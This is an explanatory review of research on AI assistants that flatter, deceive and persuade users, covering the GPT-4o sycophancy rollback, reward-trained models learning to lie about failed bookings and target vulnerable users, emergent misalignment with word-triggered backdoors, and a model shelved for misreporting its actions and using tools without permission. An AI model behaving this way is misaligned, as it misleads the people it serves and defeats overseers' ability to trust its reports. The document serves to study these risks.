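OpenAI had made several changes at once. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Others concerned the model's memory of earlier conversations and its use of more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said more simply that the update relied too much on short-term feedback. The situation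 is roughly the same in the worked example once the reward for accuracy counts for less.

The evidence before the release was mixed. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

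By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the older version, which took about a day. Outsiders can't check this account, and OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. But the company probably did overrule its own testers, since it had little to gain by admitting it.

This episode is the strongest evidence that flattery arising from training can reach ordinary users. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted it, and the company's written guidelines for its models discouraged it. The quick reversal suggests that OpenAI was not relying on flattery to keep people coming back, at least not flattery this obvious. The trial results are less reassuring, because the users whose approval persuaded OpenAI to release the model were the same ones its flattery had affected.

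### Flattering advice about quarrels

A milder form of sycophancy remained common after the update was gone. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. They examined whether models endorse what users have done or plan to do, going beyond agreement with false statements.

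One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. Another set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

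These percentages leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected what the user did. On the harmful acts, the median model took a clear side only about 1,400 times, so it probably endorsed roughly one in ten of the full set. The Reddit test is severe because it uses only posts that the forum condemned, which fixes the human rate at zero, and some of those writers may have been partly right. Cheng and colleagues report similar results with other human judges. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, is probably an average of percentage-point differences, because a relative increase can't be calculated from a human rate of zero.

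The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a model that either supported or criticised what they had done. Those who talked with the supportive model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to apologise or try to put things right.

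Users trusted the flattering model more. In this experiment and a similar one with written scenarios, they rated its competence 6% to 8% higher and its integrity 6% to 9% higher, and they were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some participants described it as "objective" or "fair". The increases are modest, but the one in integrity is troubling because people took agreement as a sign of good motives, and a model that has learned to agree with everyone will do so whatever its developer's motives are.

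In another experiment, some participants believed that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, but its flattery changed their judgement of the quarrel by a similar amount. A warmer, more human style made no significant difference to that judgement, which suggests that people were responding mainly to the agreement. Making an assistant sound more neutral may therefore not solve this problem.

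The experiments compared a supportive model with a critical one and had no neutral version, so part of the effect could come from the critical model changing people's minds. The researchers also could not know who had been right in each remembered quarrel, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The experiments do show that a model can push people in either direction on a question with no agreed answer, where they would have particular trouble noticing that it had misled them.

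Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because users prefer it. They measured whether people said they would return, which is weaker evidence than whether they did. OpenAI's reversal also shows that a company will sometimes remove flattery that users have rewarded, though that flattery was extreme and people noticed it within days. Milder flattery, such as siding with users a little too often in their quarrels, would probably attract fewer complaints.

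### Laboratory models that learned to manipulate

Five months before the ChatGPT update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what might happen if a developer trained a model directly on users' ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used a small Llama model that had already gone through safety training, and other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

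In one setting, a simulated user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or theft, and the model learned to encourage it. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, even though almost none of the original model's replies had been a problem.

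The researchers then made only some of the simulated users exploitable. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent and gave better feedback. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour with those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It was never told to look for vulnerable people. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would expect to find about two bad ones, and one who posed as a sensible user might find none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the trained models as no worse than the originals.

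The researchers created the incentive themselves by telling the simulated users what to reward. They concede that some of the feedback is unrealistic for most people, but argue that the 2% result makes this matter less. That seems reasonable, but the vulnerable users were also unusually easy to identify because their descriptions contained strong hints. Real people don't usually give such clear signs that they are gullible, although an assistant that remembers months of conversations might have plenty of clues.

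Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the manipulation. Using another model to remove problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation in place.

The ChatGPT update later confirmed part of the worry, since it also added thumbs-up data to the rewards and made the model more sycophantic. But OpenAI used other rewards alongside users' ratings, and nothing in its account suggests that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people. So far, researchers have produced targeted manipulation only with simulated users, and nobody has shown that ordinary users have encountered it.

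### More convincing without being more correct

Wen and colleagues used human judges, so their experiment is more informative about whether training can produce answers that fool people. They trained small models on two tasks, without asking them to deceive. In one, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' replies.

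Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for judging correctly. The table shows how preference training affected their judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in answers that evaluators approved | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
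| Reading, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models became barely more correct. On the reading task, they learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and with arguments that were consistent but false. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple checks that evaluators tended to run. None of this requires a model to plan anything (the section on error and deception discusses whether it could). Training reinforced whatever evaluators approved of, including convincing defences of wrong answers.

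The evaluators had little chance of checking the reading answers properly, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes. With more time they would surely have caught more mistakes. But an ordinary user who asks about pension rules or a drug interaction is often in a similar position, with a persuasive explanation and no practical way to check all of it.

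In the programming task, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. They did this because evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, and the reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as people's verdicts matched one another. Still, a developer who had better tests would use them, so the programming result probably exaggerates what happens in practice. This objection is weaker for the reading results, particularly the one that used Chatbot Arena preferences, because other developers had used the same kind of data.

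Wen and colleagues also tested a method that inspects a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent" that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models that had become misleading through preference training. Methods that detect deliberately planted deception may therefore miss deception that emerges unintentionally during training.

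The models in this study were small even by 2024 standards, and the results are little evidence of how often current assistants defend wrong answers this well. Later experiments have found similar effects with other rewards. Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants on individual customers' satisfaction, and the assistants more often claimed that products had features they lacked. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for whole audiences.

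"Moloch's Bargain" reports what happened when language models were trained to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. Training that raised sales by 6.3% also raised deceptive marketing by 14.0%. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The 188.6% increase could be a small absolute change if disinformation was rare to begin with, such as a rise from 1% of posts to about 2.9%. The simulated audiences may also reward exaggeration more or less than real ones do.

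These models wrote advertisements and campaign messages, which readers expect to be one-sided. It would be worse for an assistant to learn the same habits, because people expect it to advise them. The danger seems greatest when companies measure success by sales or time spent in conversation and then train on those numbers. Even a company with honest intentions could end up with an assistant that misleads its customers because misleading them sells slightly more.

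### Bad training on one task can spread to others

The misleading answers described so far have resembled what training rewarded. Betley, Warncke and colleagues found that the effects of training can spread much further in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained no opinions and no advice about anything else.

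The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to about 20% of the unrelated questions the researchers selected, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. When a user complained of boredom, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them feel woozy. It told another user, who was fed up with her husband, to consider hiring a hitman. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, and the effect was nearly absent in weaker models.

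Comparison models trained on secure code showed no such effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Because the insecure code was identical, the flaws themselves can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples seem to express. A model that learns to slip flaws into a trusting user's program may be learning to behave like someone who wants to harm the user. Other researchers have found internal features that support this idea, including one that resembles a "toxic persona", but the cause remains uncertain.

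Models trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice have shown similar effects, giving harmful answers up to 40% of the time. These subjects are closer to what people ask assistants about. A firm that fine-tuned a model on poor health advice, through carelessness or to sell supplements, might also make it worse at answering questions about money or relationships, which the training data didn't cover.

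The researchers chose their test questions to reveal the effect, and a language model judged the answers, so the 20% doesn't estimate how often such a model would harm its users in practice. The training data was also extreme. In one follow-up study, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and a little further training on good examples greatly reduced it. A developer who accidentally included a few bad examples would probably not produce the effect.

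Most people would notice if an assistant recommended hiring a hitman, so the spread of bad behavior beyond the topic a model was trained on might protect users. Secretly training a model to mislead people about one product could cause it to give strange answers on other topics, which could expose the scheme. But Betley and colleagues also trained a model to behave badly only when a certain word appeared in the user's message, which would make the bad behavior much harder to catch.

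### Deception in tests of newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now old, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the problem persists in newer ones. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but announced in late September that it had shelved it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, and that in some tests Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done.

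The model also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services without asking, even when this could be unsafe. But it was better at finishing its work than earlier models, which tended to stop short. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance keeping a model within its permitted limits with letting it push through obstacles.

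These accounts all rely on a report in the Wall Street Journal, and none gives the rate at which the model misreported its actions in tests. "Deceptive" is OpenAI's word, and a false report of finished work could be an error or a claim the model makes because such claims have earned approval. Nothing published so far settles which it was. Ordinary users never had access to this model. The decision to shelve it is some evidence that a company's tests can catch such behaviour before release, though OpenAI's tests failed to catch GPT-4o's flattery.

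Users of future assistants may find false claims about completed tasks harder to detect than false facts. They can look up an answer about ibuprofen elsewhere, but they may have only the assistant's word that it canceled a subscription or compared 40 insurance policies. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a simulated booking assistant learned to lie about whether it had done the job, because users liked hearing that it had. No one has shown that GPT-6.1 Astra learned to make such claims in the same way.

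According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour, keep the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6 and use further training to reward the right behaviour. That training will need a way to distinguish honest reports from those that only sound honest. The developer can check a model's report about a booking against the software's record. Checking a summary of 40 insurance policies is much harder, because a rater would have to read all the policies to notice what the summary left out.

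## How far misleading answers change beliefs and decisions

The fifth premise is that misleading answers change what people believe and decide. A slanted summary of 40 insurance policies does no harm to a customer who ignores it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, bad advice changed people's answers to physics puzzles. In one of the advertising experiments, a persuasive assistant nearly tripled how often people chose a sponsored book. Other experiments have tested beliefs about politics and conspiracy theories, and decisions about money.

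### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Language models can talk people out of conspiracy theories when researchers tell them to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can also talk people into them. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory, usually for five to ten minutes, and participants rated their confidence again. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

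The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief started at 55 on average. It rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the chosen theories false, so being right gave the model no detectable advantage on average. Being right did make large changes more common. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

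The table shows the results for six of the seven versions of the models that the researchers tested.

| Model | Change in belief when promoting the theory | Change when refuting it | False claims when promoting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
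| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

With its normal safeguards, GPT-4o tried to promote a conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, about as often as the version without them. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, and the participant ended 99% confident.

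In the third experiment, telling GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments helped much more. The rise in belief shrank to 4.55 points, while the model remained about as good at refuting theories. This was partly because the model no longer argued for the theory in about 15% of conversations. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts, and belief fell by about 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it raised belief by only 64% as much as the standard model did.

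The remaining 4.55 points came largely from paltering, such as placing true statements side by side to hint at a false conclusion. The model also did this without the accuracy instruction. In the most accurate quarter of conversations in each of the first three experiments, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points.

The seventh version was GPT-5.2, tested in the last experiment along with Claude, Gemini and Grok. It had the same instructions and permission to invent evidence, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but the other three models in this experiment didn't, and they changed beliefs more than GPT-4o had.

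### Trust and correction afterwards

In the first experiment, people trusted generative AI more after a model had misled them. Trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for their theory, and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against it. Participants also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest that this is because participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so its arguments matched their views. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that people called a flattering model objective.

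The difference in trust between the two groups is small, and in the second experiment it narrowly missed statistical significance. The paper also reports that, across all four experiments combined, people gave higher ratings to the model that refuted theories, but this contradicts the separate results and may be an error. The safer conclusion is that misleading people did not reduce their trust in the model, so customers could not count on a drop in trust to warn them if a company did this.

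Correction worked very well. At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. But conditions were nearly ideal, because the correction came within minutes and the second model had the whole transcript and the first model's instructions. If an assistant misled the man with the bad back at home, his pharmacist wouldn't know what it had told him unless he mentioned it.

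People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against a theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, that share rose by at most 9 points, even with the models that had changed beliefs the most, and none of the increases were statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring about the spread of false beliefs, but it doesn't protect the people who were persuaded.

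### Investments, supplements and public policy

People ask assistants about money and health more often than about chemtrails. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering finance, health and public policy in the UK, the US and India. Two groups talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and was instructed either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive. A third group read cards arguing for one side instead of having a conversation.

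Participants in the finance studies divided a hypothetical $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they compared two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but can leave people groggy and a slower one with few side effects. In the policy studies, they said how much they supported a national policy. The funds and supplements were fictitious, so nobody could have already had an opinion about them.

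Afterwards, participants could put some of their bonus payment towards their choice by investing it, spending it on a trial of the supplement or donating it to a campaign group. The table gives percentages calculated from the paper's counts. Its first three rows cover only people who started on the opposite side from the one the model or the cards argued for.

| Outcome | Read one-sided cards | Talked to a model with a hidden goal | Talked to a model also told to manipulate |
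|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides, public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money, public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The effect on beliefs was largest in finance, where each model at least tripled the odds that someone would change sides. In public policy, the odds roughly doubled. In health, only the model instructed to manipulate did better than the cards. The differences in the money results were statistically significant only in finance.

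These figures measure how much a conversation adds to a one-sided leaflet. The models' effect would probably have been larger compared with balanced information. The money results in finance are harder to interpret, because participants were betting on whatever mix of funds they had just chosen. Someone who resisted the model and confidently invested in the other fund would also count toward the 60% and 62%, so those percentages may reflect confidence as much as steering.

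People may be easier to mislead about their health than the health results suggest. The cards in those studies looked like reviews from other users ("Out cold in 15 minutes!"), and they changed more minds than the analysts' comments on the finance cards did. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safeguards on medical topics may have made its responses duller. A model without those safeguards, or a fairer set of cards, could have produced a very different result.

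Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, though not always in the same direction. Most of the other persuasion experiments discussed here used British or American participants, so their numbers may not apply elsewhere.

### Why more manipulation did not bring more success

In the policy studies, Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to check Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. Gemini changed the minds of 49% of people in the first case and 46% in the second, a difference that chance could easily explain.

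One possible reason is that some tactics work and others backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so when it blamed a group of outsiders or cast doubt on other people and institutions, such as the news media. If a model uses all of these tactics, their effects may cancel out. But these are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. The cause could also run the other way, if Gemini appealed to guilt mostly with people who were already resisting.

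The counts are also rough. The language model's labels matched human judgements only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult examples, and random counting errors would make any real connection look weaker than it is.

Both versions also argued persistently for one side, and those arguments may have produced most of the effect. If so, extra guilt or urgency would have made little difference. This would fit the earlier experiments in which a model lost most of its effect when it tried to refute conspiracy theories without facts.

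Manipulative instructions did make a difference in two other comparisons. In finance, 49% of people who already leaned the model's way moved much further in that direction when the model had those instructions, compared with 42% when it had only the goal. In health, 55% changed their minds with the instructions and 41% with only the goal. Although the instructions had an effect in these cases, the results show that counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to predict whether a model will change people's minds. An auditor who relied on such counts could pass a model that was steering nearly half of its users.

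### Persuading by the number of claims

If one-sided argument causes most of the change in beliefs, it matters which kind of argument persuades best. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The study randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to people's moral values or presenting facts and evidence.

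Facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values worked less well than that basic instruction. Information about the individual user added less than one point, so these results give little support to the popular fear of messages tailored to each person's psychology. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

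But the models became less accurate as they made more claims. When GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points. Each conversation would contain about 22 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average across all conditions of under 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

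The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of good ones and starts making false claims. If so, a campaign that asked only for a persuasive, well-informed assistant could unintentionally get one that misleads voters.

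AI models can fill a conversation with claims faster than people can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations about British policy and charitable giving. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI models shifted opinions by about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000.

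The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This raised their score to 9.7 points, but the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The AI did no better than the debaters when it had to write about as briefly and slowly as they did, with messages of around 50 words sent a minute and a half apart. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

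Listeners could not tell which claims were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied. They felt they had learned about as much from false claims as from true ones. This agrees with the evidence for the third premise, but the conversations here were about familiar national issues instead of puzzles.

In the last of these experiments, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. The sums were small and giving to a children's charity is unlikely to be harmful, but a fraudulent charity could use the same model if the model complied with its requests.

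### How often it happens in ordinary conversations

In all of these experiments, researchers had told the model to persuade. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations between consumers and Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Software that sorts and summarises conversations while protecting users' privacy rated each one for its potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own moral judgement, or lead to actions that didn't fit the user's values.

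Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in about 0.076% of conversations, or 1 in 1,300. The researchers also looked in the text for signs that harm had actually occurred, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%.

In some cases, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution, and some users then acted on conspiracy theories it had endorsed. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and advised them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users sent the messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Nobody seems to have wanted Claude to do this, so these are examples of emergent output.

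The rates could be too low or too high. They could be too low because the software saw only one conversation at a time, and most people don't come back to report what they did with the advice. If an assistant steered the man with back pain towards an overpriced brand, he would buy it and the transcript would look normal. The rates could be too high because a user who states a false belief may have held it for years before talking to Claude. At rates this low, even occasional mistakes by the software could also make up a good part of the total.

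The average over all conversations also includes many that had little chance of distorting anything, such as requests to fix computer code. The rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only reflect a change in who gave ratings. These conversations also received more thumbs-up ratings than average, and OpenAI had added such ratings when training the ChatGPT update that flattered users.

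The study is therefore decent evidence that flagrant cases are rare on one company's assistant, Claude. It is much weaker evidence about subtle cases, and no evidence about how users would fare if the company had told Claude to mislead them.

### What would shrink these effects

The participants were paid to read what the model wrote. Few people would spend ten minutes reading an AI's arguments about housing policy outside an experiment, and both Hackenburg studies describe this as a serious limit on political persuasion. It may matter less than it seems, since participants in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges without losing pay and stayed for seven on average. It may also matter less for people who ask an assistant about a rash or a pension, because they chose the subject and want to read the answer.

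Many of the beliefs in these experiments were weak. Costello and colleagues chose people who were undecided, and few people feel strongly about an imaginary investment fund. The same conversation would presumably have less effect on a committed sceptic, or on someone whose friends all share the same political views. But people often consult an assistant because they haven't made up their minds, so the experiments may be fairly realistic for everyday advice.

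The effects of a single conversation also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the shift in opinion remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in their newer experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions on policy again, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. Of the people who had talked about Save the Children, those who had talked to the AI were no longer detectably more generous. The small effect that remained after so long suggests that people had not just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

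How long a misleading answer's effect must last to matter depends on what the person is deciding. A government that wants citizens to think well of it needs a lasting change in opinion, so it would have to keep persuading them if the effect faded. A manufacturer selling a box of painkillers needs the effect to last only until the customer pays. Someone who moves their pension on bad advice may live with the result for decades, even if they forget the argument within weeks.

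Access to other sources of information probably reduces the effect the most. Participants in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues could not leave the browser window, so they couldn't look anything up. At home, people hear from doctors, newspapers and relatives, some of whom will contradict the assistant. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments show how much a good rebuttal can do. But an assistant can also weaken trust in other sources, since casting doubt on other people and institutions was one of the tactics associated with success in the policy studies.

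### What might enlarge them

Participants talked to a stranger, usually once about each topic. Many users return to the same assistant every day, and it may remember their earlier conversations. Regular repetition could restore an effect that would otherwise fade, though Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. They also point out that messages from people we know can be unusually persuasive, so a friend or a family doctor might have done better than the debaters in their experiments. An assistant that a user has come to regard as a friend could have the same advantage.

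The only evidence that bears on long-term use is mixed. When Costello and colleagues combined their four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. For each standard deviation of extra trust, the gap between the effects of promoting and refuting a theory grew by 5.4 points. But frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, by 4.2 points on the same measure. They may have learned where assistants go wrong, or they may have been more sceptical to begin with. If trust grows with use, the two effects would oppose each other, and an experiment would have to follow the same users for months to find out which is stronger.

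## What protects users, and how well it works

People who ask an assistant for advice at home have no researcher to correct them afterwards, so any protection has to come earlier, from the model's training, rules that bind the company, or something on the user's screen, such as a warning. Better training can reduce invented facts and flattery, but it doesn't stop an owner who wants users misled. Warnings could in principle help with both problems, since they act on the user rather than the model.

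### Labels and warnings

The simplest safeguard is a label telling people that they are talking to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know this. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a label on 1,500 British adults the week before the rule took effect. Everyone chatted with the same model, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and a card quoting the model's instructions, including the side it should take and the order to conceal its aim.

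Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with one. At least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI, so people learned nothing new from the label. Among those who saw the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Perhaps the British participants became suspicious because the AI had been told to hide its intent to persuade, which is more unusual than the intent itself. The experiment can't confirm this because the card disclosed everything at once. The card was also truthful, and a campaign that wanted to mislead people would be unlikely to quote its own instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

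Warnings about flattery seem to do less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real quarrel, and it took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use it again, but each difference was less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The banner did not make people significantly less sure that they had been right, or significantly more willing to make amends. These results are consistent with a small benefit, but not with one large enough to solve the problem.

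People may accept that a chatbot flatters its users and still believe it is being fair to them. Some even find a disclaimer reassuring. One participant in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) felt more confident in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.

### Alerts during the conversation

Users can't tell from a warning at the top of the screen which sentence to doubt. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat window that flags manipulation as it happens. They asked 488 Americans to pick a topic and seek advice from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful. For example, if someone asked about managing money, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions.

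About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the others saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could click the reply to highlight the manipulative phrase and read an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. They could also open a summary, laid out like a nutrition label, that counted the tactics used so far.

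Belief in the claim the model was promoting rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without the alerts and by 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. Participants' average rating of their trust in the AI's good intentions, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.51 with the alerts and 5.02 without them. So people who got no alerts tended to think the assistant meant well, even after at least seven messages in which it tried to steer them towards harm.

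Trust in AI assistants in general also fell, but the alerts explain only part of this. Participants gave their final ratings after being told about the manipulation, and trust fell in both groups. The fall was significantly larger with the alerts on only one of the four questions, which asked whether assistants have their users' best interests in mind. Agreement went from 4.61 to 4.18 with the alerts, and from 4.60 to 4.54 without them.

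This is the most promising result for any safeguard on the user's screen, but the alerts relied on information that wouldn't be available in practice. Before each reply, the model wrote down which tactic and incentive it would use, and the interface based its alerts on that plan. A company secretly steering its customers would not share such a plan. Smith and colleagues also had a language model try to detect the tactics from the text alone, but its labels agreed with human judgements barely more often than chance. The two humans agreed only moderately with each other.

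The model in this experiment was always manipulative, so the alerts never raised a false alarm about an honest assistant. The experiment therefore can't show whether similar alerts would lead people to reject good advice. It also lasted only one session, and people may learn to ignore alerts they see every day.

### When an adviser admits a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also make people more likely to follow advice they distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) paired people recruited in Pittsburgh as advisers and choosers. The chooser picked one of two dice rolls, A or B, to win a prize, and A offered clearly better prizes. Some advisers got a roll of their own only if the chooser picked B.

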